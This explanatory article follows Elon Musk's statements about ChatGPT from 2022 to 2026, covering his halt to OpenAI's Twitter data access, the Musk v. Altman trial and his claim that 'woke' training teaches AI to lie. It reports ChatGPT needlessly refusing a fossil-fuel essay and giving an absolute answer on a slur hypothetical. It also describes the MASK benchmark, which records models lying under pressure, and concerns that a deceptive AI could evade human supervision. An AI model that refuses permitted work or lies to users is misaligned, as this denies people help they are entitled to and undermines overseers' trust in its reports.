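# How Elon Musk went from calling ChatGPT "scary good" to calling it "woke" and trained to lie

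## What did Musk say about ChatGPT, and when?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed requests in ordinary prose. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and it gained a million users in less than a week. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had helped found OpenAI seven years earlier and had since left. On 3 December he called ChatGPT "scary good". By the end of the month he had cut off OpenAI's access to data from Twitter, the social network he had just bought, and had twice warned that training an AI to lie was dangerous.

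### Musk and OpenAI before ChatGPT

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman among its founders. *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk* (Bernard, 2023) connects its creation with a fear Musk had voiced in 2014. That year he recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the danger of machines that surpass human intelligence, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) takes its title from another of his old warnings. In 2015 he thought the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

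Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said this would avoid a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own work on AI. A year later, Musk added that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do", according to *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press report in Fortune. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. In 2020, as Bernard recounts, Musk wrote that OpenAI "should be more open" and that his confidence in its research director, Dario Amodei, on safety was "not high". When ChatGPT came out, Musk had been criticising OpenAI in public for more than two years.

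Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and over the following months dismissed many of the employees who policed its content. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023) describes him as an opponent of most policing of online content. OpenAI had trained a kind of content policing into ChatGPT before releasing it.

The model behind ChatGPT first learned to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. A model with only this training will continue a racist joke as readily as a recipe. OpenAI then applied fine-tuning, further training that shapes how a model answers and what it declines. Human trainers wrote example conversations and ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to imitate their rankings, then adjusted the chatbot until its replies scored well. Where the trainers preferred a polite refusal to a hateful answer, the chatbot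 learned to refuse. Because it learns this from examples, it can also refuse harmless requests that resemble the bad ones. The BBC's *ChatGPT*, a news report from the days after the release, carried OpenAI's own warning that training for caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly.

The people who rated answers worked from written guidelines, some of which OpenAI published in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the guidelines gave hateful content and glorifying violence as examples of what to avoid, and had a section on "culture war" topics such as abortion and transgender rights. They also allowed the chatbot to give "an argument for using more fossil fuels". The guidelines dated from July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December based on what it had learned from the launch.

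### December 2022 to April 2023

Musk made most of his early remarks about ChatGPT on Twitter, and news reports reproduce them. *Elon Musk's history with OpenAI* (Mollman, 2022) quotes his two posts from the first weekend, and Prakash quotes those from 16 December and early February. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, quotes his Christmas Eve post. The technology site TechBriefly covers the TruthGPT post and the March open letter, and the Associated Press report in Fortune covers the television interview.

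| Date | What Musk said or did | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2022 | "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI." | Addressed to Altman, by now OpenAI's chief executive |
| 4 December 2022 | "I just learned that OpenAI had access to Twitter database for training"; he put it "on pause for now" | His own discovery, as he told it, of the arrangement |
| 16 December 2022 | "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly" | A complaint by Altman about users who coaxed racist and sexist answers out of OpenAI's tools and then took offence |
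| 24 December 2022 | "There is great danger in training an AI to lie" | A screenshot in which ChatGPT declined to argue for fossil fuels |
| 6 February 2023 | "Concerning" | ChatGPT's answer to a hypothetical question about a racial slur |
| 17 February 2023 | "What we need is TruthGPT" | He attacked OpenAI's ties to Microsoft on the same day |
| March 2023 | Signed an open letter calling for a halt to "Giant AI experiments" | The arrival of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model |
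| 17 April 2023 | ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" | An interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News |

Read in full, Musk's "scary good" post reads more as a warning than as a compliment he later withdrew. Its second sentence is only about danger, and repeats in milder words what he had been telling audiences since 2014. Altman answered it as a warning in the first days after ChatGPT's release. He agreed "on being close to dangerously strong AI", and gave the example of a system that "poses e.g. a huge cybersecurity risk". He also thought that "real AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person) could come within the next decade. His reply appears in an explainer on elkking.pages.dev, which looks like a copy of an article from the technology site ZDNET.

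Musk's first comments about ChatGPT also touched on politics. In the same days, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, he complained that the news media were giving ChatGPT little coverage because it "is not a far left cause". His complaint was about journalists, and if anything it set ChatGPT apart from the left-wing causes he thought the press preferred.

The Twitter post came the next day. Gulf News places it on a Sunday, which makes it 4 December. Musk gave reasons related to OpenAI's governance and revenue and did not mention how the chatbot answered.

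Musk's first post about "woke" AI came on 16 December, thirteen days after he called ChatGPT "scary good". The post refers to "training AI" in general and does not name ChatGPT. The link to ChatGPT comes from the person he was answering, OpenAI's chief executive. Prakash takes the post to mean that Musk opposed any filter on ChatGPT's responses, which goes further than his words do. Zahn (2023) stayed closer to the text in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*, writing for ABC News that the post accused OpenAI of training AI to be woke. That is a fair reading, given whom Musk was answering, though he only implied the accusation.

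He was more direct at Christmas, when he replied to Alex Epstein, who writes books defending fossil fuels. Epstein had posted a screenshot of ChatGPT refusing his request. Chicago Boyz, a group blog, dates Epstein's post to Friday, 23 December, while The Post Millennial dates the exchange to Saturday. A post from late Friday evening in California would carry Saturday's date in New York, which may explain the difference. Musk probably replied on 24 December, and the 23rd is the only serious alternative.

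Many accounts date Musk's attacks to early 2023, probably because he posted much more about ChatGPT in February and newspapers then had a business story to attach to his posts. Besides "Concerning" (dated in Prakash, 2023, *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company*), he wrote "It is a serious concern" about a screenshot in which ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Donald Trump. The tweet he was answering drew 29 million views, according to Semafor. On 17 February he called for "TruthGPT" and, in a separate post, described OpenAI as a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Ten days later the technology news site The Information reported that he was talking to researchers about a lab to compete with OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin, a former DeepMind researcher whom Musk had approached, told the site that the aim was better reasoning and "factualness".

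The next day Musk posted a meme in which "BasedAI" swept away both "Woke AI" and "Closed AI". "Based" is internet slang, popular on the right, for someone unafraid to voice controversial opinions. Perrigo (2023) notes in *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* that, a day after posting the meme, Musk told Tesla's investors AI was "quite a dangerous technology" and said, "I fear I may have done some things to accelerate it". A little over a week later, on 9 March, he incorporated xAI in Nevada, which released the chatbot Grok that November.

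Later in March, soon after founding a competitor to OpenAI, Musk signed the open letter. InvestorPlace's *Could Elon Musk’s ‘TruthGPT’ Rival AI From Microsoft and Google?* summarised it as a call for an immediate halt to work on models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter also warned that AI might come to outnumber and replace people. Musk had already voiced this concern on 3 December, but the letter made it the basis of a demand to the whole industry.

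Musk combined the two complaints in his interview with Carlson, which Fox recorded on 13 April and broadcast on 17 April. He said that AI could destroy humanity and that he favoured regulating it. Daily Sabah also quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie". He announced that he would build TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI", as the safer alternative. In December he had written about danger and lying in separate posts, responding to different prompts, but in April he presented them as one problem that TruthGPT would solve.

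### From 2024 to 2026

Musk has kept using the language of those first months. In May 2024, at a conference held by the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, he said that AI "should not be taught to lie". Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* quotes the remark as part of an effort, led by Musk, to redefine "AI safety" as removing limits on what AI may say. He was again speaking of AI in general, and by then he was selling his own chatbot, Grok.

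In January 2026 Musk's complaint shifted to safety. He shared a news report about a murder-suicide that allegedly involved heavy use of ChatGPT, and called it "diabolical". To be safe, he wrote, an AI must seek the truth and "not pander to delusions". Soon afterwards he shared a claim by DogeDesigner, an influencer who mostly covers cryptocurrency, that ChatGPT was linked to nine deaths, and wrote, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." Asianet Newsable reported the claim as including five alleged suicides, while SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported it as nine suicides.

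Altman replied on 20 January, and Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide* quotes his answer. "Sometimes you complain about ChatGPT being too restrictive," he wrote, and in cases like this "you claim it's too relaxed". He said almost a billion people used the chatbot, some of them in fragile mental states, and OpenAI had to protect those users without making the tool useless to everyone else. He also criticised Musk's own products, saying that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that he would not "even start on some of the Grok decisions". On 16 January, California's attorney general had ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of people without their consent. Musk does not appear to have answered Altman.

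Altman's description of the record is accurate. At Christmas 2022 and in February 2023, Musk objected to ChatGPT because it refused requests, and in January 2026 because it had allegedly gone along with a disturbed man's beliefs. These complaints can be consistent, although SFist called them contradictory. A chatbot can decline a legitimate request one day and flatter a delusion another, and someone who cares about truthful answers could reasonably object to both. Musk's wording fits that reading, since he asked for truth-seeking in both 2023 and 2026. But his warning to families went well beyond a call for truthful answers, and he issued it as the owner of a competing chatbot while his lawsuit against OpenAI was heading for trial.

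Musk's remarks that have made news since June 2026 are more about OpenAI and its rivals than about ChatGPT's answers. In July he wrote that "no company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable", as Zimmermann reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). He was ranking those models above OpenAI's. They come from Anthropic, co-founded by Dario Amodei, whose approach to safety Musk had doubted in 2020. At the end of August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX had bought. Musk responded that he could not care less, according to Sîrbu's Romanian-language report, *OpenAI, nouă mutare în conflictul cu Musk, care lovește în Cursor* (2026). Within days he insulted OpenAI's leaders with a word that Semana printed only in part in the headline of *Elon Musk insultó a OpenAI y lanzó duro ataque contra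 Sam Altman* (2026).

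## Why did he cut off OpenAI's Twitter data and attack the company?

Musk explained why he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's database on the day he announced it, 4 December 2022. He wrote that he needed to "understand more about governance structure & revenue plans going forward" and that OpenAI "was started as open-source and non-profit. Neither are still true" (Business Standard, *CEO Elon Musk pauses OpenAI chatbot's access to Twitter's database*, 2022).

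He was partly right, because OpenAI had promised at its founding to share its code, but by 2022 it kept its main models to itself and ran a profit-making arm. However, a nonprofit still governed that arm and capped investors' profits, as an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in April 2023. Many OpenAI employees had also wanted to withhold some of the code because people could use it to produce and spread falsehoods faster.

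The Times, in an article that the Las Vegas Sun republished, reported another reason for the pause. Two anonymous people with knowledge of the matter told the paper that OpenAI had been paying Twitter about $2 million a year for a feed of every tweet, and that Musk thought this was too little. Musk did not respond to the paper's request for comment. The sources' account fits his phrase "revenue plans", since a company that expected to earn a great deal from ChatGPT could afford to pay more for the text that went into it.

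The $2 million a year that OpenAI had been paying was roughly four-fifths of the highest price Twitter later charged under Musk. By April 2023, Twitter was charging businesses between $42,000 and $210,000 a month for automated access to its data, or up to about $2.5 million a year, according to Meyer (2023), in *‘Lawsuit time’: Elon Musk explodes after Microsoft’s Twitter ad snub*. OpenAI's price may still have been low if a complete feed was worth more than what those customers received.

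Musk raised the subject again on 19 April 2023, after Microsoft told advertisers they would soon be unable to manage their Twitter campaigns through its advertising platform. "They trained illegally using Twitter data," he wrote. "Lawsuit time." He accused Microsoft of "ripping off the Twitter database", and that week he also backed Reddit's decision to charge large companies for access to its posts. Meyer thought he was at least partly defending a principle about using a site's data to train AI. But when a lawyer asked him in 2026 why his own company, xAI, had used OpenAI's models in its training, he replied, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). The lawsuit he eventually brought against Microsoft was over its part in OpenAI's shift to a for-profit business.

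The effect of the pause on OpenAI is unknown. The company had already trained and released ChatGPT, so losing the feed could only affect later models. It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's training text came from Twitter, or whether the company kept using the tweets it already had.

### The private messages

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accusing the two men of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The evidence included private messages between Musk and Altman from the months around ChatGPT's release.

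In late 2022 Musk heard that Microsoft was investing $10 billion in OpenAI. He texted Altman that he "was disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation" when he had provided almost all of its early funding, and called the situation a "bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad," and added that OpenAI had offered Musk shares when it set up its for-profit arm but he had not wanted them. techyes' *What’s going on here this is a bait and switch* (2026), apparently a copy of The Verge's trial coverage, quotes this exchange. Altman then offered Musk another chance to buy stock, which Musk told the jury "felt like a bribe".

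Reports on the trial give only late 2022 as the date of these texts. If Musk sent them in October, he was already angry with OpenAI when he called ChatGPT "scary good". If he sent them in December, they were part of the same dispute as the pause. Either way, he was asking Altman in private about who controlled OpenAI and who would profit from it, as he did on Twitter.

By February 2023 Musk was attacking OpenAI in public. On the 17th he described it as a profit-seeking company controlled by Microsoft, and Altman wrote to him the next day. Altman recalled a television interview in which Musk had talked about how hard it was when his heroes attacked him. "you're my hero and that's what it feels like when you attack openai," he wrote, in a message that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *2023 email* reproduces. Altman conceded that OpenAI had made mistakes, but he thought it had ensured that neither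 Google nor anyone else was on course for sole control of AGI, which he believed both men considered critical. Musk apologised for hurting him and said that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

That reply is the best evidence that Musk attacked OpenAI out of fear. He wrote it privately, to someone who knew him well, about a year before he went to court. But it is very short, and he did not explain what OpenAI was doing that put civilization at risk. Altman had invited him to talk about Google, the danger that first brought them together, and Musk did not accept the invitation. Musk was also apologising to a hurt friend, which gave him some incentive to offer the noblest of his reasons.

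### Musk v. Altman

Musk testified for more than seven hours over three days. He said he had started OpenAI because Google co-founder Larry Page did not seem to mind AI wiping out humanity, and had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than machines. Musk wanted the opposite of Google, which to him meant an open-source nonprofit. He said he had supplied the idea, the name, the early money and several of the key people, and that the others had then broken their promise to keep it a charity.

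Some of Musk's most useful evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote afterwards that if they changed its legal form three months later, "then it was a lie". He also expected that Musk would be able to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end". *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the notes at length, along with a nonprofit-law professor who doubted that they would be enough. The professor pointed out that a charity may own a profitable subsidiary, so Musk needed to show that someone had explicitly promised him never to create one.

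OpenAI's lawyers said that nobody had made such a promise. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), they argued that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control of the company. They also had documents, including a November 2015 email, sent before OpenAI launched, in which Musk told Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity. In 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority stake and appoint four of twelve directors, while Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would appoint one each.

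Musk told the jury that his majority was supposed to shrink quickly as investors joined. He called it the "final straw" when his co-founders objected to terms that, he said, they had already accepted. One of them, Brockman, had described the negotiations in his notes as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", two months before the assurances about staying a nonprofit. Both sides had been willing to consider a for-profit OpenAI, but they fell out over who would run it. Musk responded that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies and objected only to converting a charity into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too".

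Musk's account of how much he gave OpenAI changed under oath. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million. On the stand, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," but added that he had also given his reputation and his ideas. He had used the higher figure to win sympathy for his complaint about the company's conversion, though $38 million is still a large gift and the complaint does not depend on the amount.

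Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's lawyers, in closing arguments, described Musk as a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". That was an exaggeration, because Brockman's notes corroborate some of his account. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jurors that OpenAI could not win if they did not believe Altman.

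On 18 May, after about two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whom to believe about the promise. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. Musk had three years to sue, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had argued that any harm to him happened before 2021. Musk said he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances.

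The time limit also makes his testimony weaker evidence. Musk told the court that in late 2022 he lost confidence in Altman's willingness to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. He needed a late date, because a discovery in 2022 would have put his 2024 lawsuit within the limit. Under cross-examination, he also said he had started to lose trust in the team around 2017. The "bait and switch" texts are better evidence of how he felt in 2022, since he wrote them before he sued.

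The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). They therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise or enriched themselves unlawfully, and they made no finding about why Musk turned on OpenAI. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It is unclear whether he has since filed. DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. Musk also had antitrust claims against OpenAI that the trial had not covered. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust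 claims*, expected the trial testimony about how fiercely AI companies compete to make those claims harder to prove.

### Fear, grievance, money and rivalry

Musk feared AI long before OpenAI had a product. In early 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to humanity's survival and later organised the open letter he signed in March 2023. Experts who had discussed AI with him told the Times they thought his fear was sincere. Others thought he was also promoting his companies. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had attended AI events with him, scorned his warnings about killer robots: "A car that his company made has already killed somebody."

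Even if the fear is genuine, it does not explain the pause very well. Withholding tweets from OpenAI would do little to make its chatbot safer, and Musk's questions that day were about governance and revenue. He might reply that these are safety questions, because a company pursuing profit will take more risks. He told Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that he did not want AI to become a "profit-maximizing demon from hell". But by then he had founded his own for-profit AI company, xAI. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him at the trial whether xAI carried the same risk, he said yes.

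Grievance over OpenAI's change of structure fits Musk's own words much better. He raised it in the "bait and switch" texts, in his posts about the pause, and again in February and March 2023. But the timing is harder to explain, because OpenAI had set up its profit-making arm and taken Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019, and Musk did not cut off its data when he bought Twitter in October 2022. By his own account, he did not yet know that OpenAI had the data. Microsoft's new investment was also much larger. He testified that Microsoft could not possibly be giving away $10 billion, which suggests that he had been able to think of the earlier money as closer to a donation. He had also turned down shares that were now worth a great deal, which may have made the news harder to take.

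The price of the data could explain the pause, but little of what Musk did afterward. He had already cut off the data when he began his series of attacks in February, and there is no report that he offered to restore it for a higher fee. Two million dollars a year was also a small sum to a man who had just paid $44 billion for Twitter.

The evidence that rivalry was a motive begins in February 2023, after Musk had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data in early December. On February 25, Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member and the mother of four of Musk's children, texted a friend that she had to resign from the board because "E's effort has become well known". Altman had called her that day to tell her to leave. Musk incorporated X.AI less than two weeks later. He had also suggested that Twitter would use its own data to train something like ChatGPT, and Twitter had hired two researchers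 from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. An effort that was "well known" by late February must have started earlier, possibly before the pause. If so, Musk was denying a competitor data that he wanted for himself. Nothing made public from the trial shows that he had such a plan when he paused the access.

OpenAI's lawyers said that rivalry also explained the lawsuit. "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor," Savitt told the jury (Time, 2026). Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to himself. But he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the company's conversion, which would have badly damaged xAI's strongest rival. In February 2025, while the case was under way, a group of investors led by xAI offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets.

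Grievance therefore best explains the pause, and the price of the data is a plausible second reason. From February 2023, rivalry almost certainly played a part too, and his motives become hard to separate. People who had discussed AI with Musk told the Times that he considered his own projects safer than his competitors'. If he believed that, he could have seen taking business from OpenAI as a way to protect the public.

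## What did he mean by training an AI to lie, and why did he call it deadly?

Musk called it lying when ChatGPT declined a request or made a moral judgement, but neither is a lie in the ordinary sense. Many AI researchers share his fear of a powerful AI that deceives people, but he never showed that teaching a chatbot to be politically correct would produce one.

Musk gave his clearest definition in July 2023, when he introduced xAI in a live audio discussion on Twitter. In a machine-made transcript on Readwise, he describes political correctness as training an AI "to not say what it actually thinks is true". Three months earlier he had told Tucker Carlson that it was "another way of saying untruthful things", according to SFist's *Elon Musk Goes On Tucker Carlson* (2023). Only the July definition describes lying, because a chatbot that repeats a popular mistake says something untrue without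 hiding anything.

### Fossil fuels and the bomb

In December 2022 Alex Epstein asked ChatGPT for ten paragraphs arguing "for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness". It replied that this "goes against my programming" and that fossil fuels harm the environment and contribute to climate change. Epstein asked Altman to explain the policy. He also posted an argument for fossil fuels that ChatGPT had written for him a few weeks earlier. The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk warns there's great danger in training AI to lie* quotes that argument at length.

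Other people got different answers. Fox News asked ChatGPT the question in December and got an answer describing ten benefits of fossil fuels, but ChatGPT refused when Fox asked again in early 2023. A writer at Chicago Boyz typed in Epstein's exact words a couple of days after he did and got "a pretty decent essay", but did not save it. When the writer tried again in the new year, for *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*, ChatGPT refused. The writer then asked what the best argument would be if somebody else made one, and ChatGPT listed ten points, including affordability, reliability and jobs.

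Epstein's screenshot is therefore weaker evidence than he thought of what OpenAI trained ChatGPT to do. It shows a single reply, and a chatbot picks its words partly by chance. OpenAI was also still changing the model. The refusals do look like learned behavior, since three people ran into them over several weeks. But a small change of wording got around them, and OpenAI's written guidelines for its raters expressly allowed arguments for fossil fuels.

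Altman told Epstein that the refusal was "unintended". That is believable, since OpenAI had already warned of needless refusals. Chicago Boyz thought the phrase "goes against my programming" showed that people had made the change deliberately. But ChatGPT could not inspect its own training, and it generated sentences about its programming the same way it generated everything else.

ChatGPT's answer about the racial slur was steadier. Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, posted it on 5 February 2023. In his hypothetical, a nuclear bomb is about to kill millions of people, and the only way to disarm it is to say a racial slur aloud where nobody can hear. ChatGPT replied that it is "never morally acceptable to utter a racial slur" (Villarreal, 2023, *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'*).

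Goforth's *People are mad ChatGPT isn't falling for their absurd hypotheticals* said the Daily Dot got a similar answer in its own test. National Review's *Why You Can't Make ChatBotAI Say Racial Slurs, No Matter What* said the chatbot "always" responded this way, even when saying the word would make Russia withdraw from Ukraine. In this case, OpenAI's training was very probably responsible, whether or not anyone at the company wanted such an absolute rule. The answer was also a bad one, because almost anyone would say the word to save millions of lives.

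### Refusal, judgement, slant and lie

Musk uses "lie" to mean a refusal, a moral judgement, a political slant or an actual lie. The fossil-fuel case shows why it helps to distinguish them.

ChatGPT mainly refused Epstein's request, much as a lawyer might turn down a case without saying anything false about the client. Refusals can still do harm, and Chicago Boyz had a good point that courts and debating societies depend on people being willing to argue either side. But Epstein knew that ChatGPT had refused him and could look for his argument elsewhere, while someone who believes a lie has no reason to look.

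ChatGPT also made a moral judgement. In the blog's retest it objected that an argument for fossil fuels would go against "the principles of sustainability". Epstein disagrees, but he has no reason to think that ChatGPT secretly agreed with him. The slur answer was purely a moral judgement. At the xAI launch Musk suggested a better way to handle matters of opinion, in which an AI could explain what follows from each belief. ChatGPT's flat "never" didn't meet that standard, but it wasn't a lie.

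In the retests, ChatGPT went straight on to recommend wind, solar and hydropower, and Epstein complained that it had left nuclear power out of its suggestions to him. But a political slant only shows up when answers to opposing requests are compared. If ChatGPT would have readily written ten paragraphs against fossil fuels, it was treating the two sides differently. Testing for a slant takes many such paired requests, which researchers have since run. Even a heavily slanted chatbot isn't necessarily lying, just as a committed socialist or conservative isn't lying when giving an honest opinion.

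ChatGPT would have been lying only if it had contradicted what it otherwise treated as true. It correctly told Epstein that fossil fuels contribute to climate change. It did not deny their benefits, and it listed them readily when the blogger asked indirectly. Its remark about its programming was false if it referred to OpenAI's written policy, but this looks more like a mistake than a deception.

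The essay that Epstein preferred comes closer to a lie than the refusal does, and would have been a better example for Musk to pick. It said there was "a lack of concrete evidence" that human activity is the main cause of climate change, which is false and conflicts with what ChatGPT told Epstein when it refused. However, Epstein had asked for one side of an argument and knew what he was getting.

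### The argument for danger

Musk never set out his whole argument in one place. Put together from the Carlson interview and the xAI launch, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Training an AI to be politically correct means training it to say things it does not hold to be true, which teaches it to deceive.
2. A deceptive AI becomes extremely dangerous once it is powerful enough.
3. An AI built to seek the truth would find humanity interesting, and so would be unlikely to destroy it.

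If he is right, a chatbot's excessive caution about fossil fuels is an early sign of a fault that could one day kill people, which would explain why he used the word "deadly". TruthGPT would then be a safety project as well as a political one.

### Does political correctness teach deception?

Some of Musk's critics in 2023 thought a chatbot could not lie. Gaumond and Wittes (2023), in *It Was Smart for an AI*, wrote that ChatGPT "is not trying to deceive anyone". The ethicist Tanya Goodin told The Daily Beast, in *Why 'Woke' Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*, that calling it woke gave "a suggestion of sentience". If a language model has no beliefs, Musk's talk of what an AI "actually thinks" makes no sense.

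*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), published two years later, is the best reply to them. It tests for lying in a way that does not depend on whether a model has a mind. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to say otherwise. The model lies when it makes a statement that contradicts that belief in order to get someone to accept the statement as true.

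Their test has 1,500 cases, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first give the model a task in which a false statement would be convenient, and record what it says. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second language model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and software compares the answers. The researchers do not count a lie if the model dodges the question under pressure or has no stable belief.

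The method seems to work reasonably well. People who labelled a sample of 150 cases by hand agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. The researchers also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the test results in 83.6% of the clear cases.

| Model | Company | Share of cases in which it lied |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | xAI | 63.0% |
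| o3-mini | OpenAI | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 44.5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 43.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 26.6% |

Grok 2 had the highest rate of lying among the ten models in the main comparison, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest. The test cases are built to provoke lies, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

Later in 2025 xAI made MASK part of its safety rules. It would release only models that lied in "less than 1 out of 2" cases, a limit that AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised as far too loose. The following week xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that lied in 71.9% of cases. According to the version of that article on the forum LessWrong, xAI said this was not a serious concern because it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant.

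LLM Stats' *MASK*, a page that collects published scores, lists the later Grok 4.1 Thinking at 0.51. It is unclear whether that is the share of honest or dishonest answers, so the model either lied in about half the cases or failed to answer honestly in about half. In 2026, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reported on a variant called "MASK-Rectified", which may not be comparable with the original. The company corrected the MASK results in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the card's date.

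MASK supports part of the first step in Musk's argument. Models do say things that contradict what they otherwise treat as true. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power got more facts right but tended to be less honest. They think differences in honesty come largely from design and fine-tuning, so a company could train a model to be dishonest, as Musk feared.

But the models in MASK lied because they complied too readily with what someone wanted, while Epstein complained that ChatGPT refused his request. MASK would treat that refusal as an evasion. Some of its cases involve requests for material that could mislead other people, so the essay casting doubt on human-caused warming comes closer to what the test counts as a lie. The slur question could not appear in MASK, which leaves out matters of opinion.

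Other critics objected to the link Musk drew between truth and politics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Zahn that Musk needed to "separate the truth from the politics" if he wanted people to believe him about truth. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said, "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me.'"

If "woke" meant "lie", rewarding a model for telling the truth should make it less left-leaning. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) at MIT tested something close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during fine-tuning, to score true statements above false ones. The statements came from four collections: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods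 written by other AI models. The researchers removed the little political material they found.

They combined three sizes of model with four collections, and each of the twelve combinations scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The left lean was strong on labour unions and renewable energy, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

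That is evidence against using "woke" as a synonym for "false." It does not show that the left is correct about politics, since many of the statements express values that facts alone can't confirm. Musk could reply that the truths the researchers used were slanted, particularly those from Wikipedia, but the science questions also produced a left lean in at least two of the three model sizes.

Fulay and colleagues caution that any such collection of data is an imperfect stand-in for truth, and that the models may have learned quirks of wording instead. They checked for this with a much simpler model that uses only short runs of words, and concluded that style might explain the lean for the AI-written facts, but probably not for the other three collections. An AI model also wrote the political statements, which could have introduced a bias. The researchers could not say where the lean came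 from. They used small models that are now several years old, so today's chatbots might behave differently.

### Is a deceptive AI dangerous?

Musk's warning about the danger is much better supported. Marcus agreed with him that failing to make AI truthful and reliable would be a safety risk. In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI wrote that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). People who cannot check an AI's work have to rely partly on what it tells them, and a deceptive AI could hide a fault until it was too late to fix.

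Musk's example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At the xAI launch, he said HAL had orders to bring its crew to a monolith without telling them about it, so it decided to kill them and deliver the bodies. He concluded that nobody should give an AI impossible objectives or force it to lie. Unlike HAL, which hid its mission from the crew, ChatGPT openly told Epstein what it would not do.

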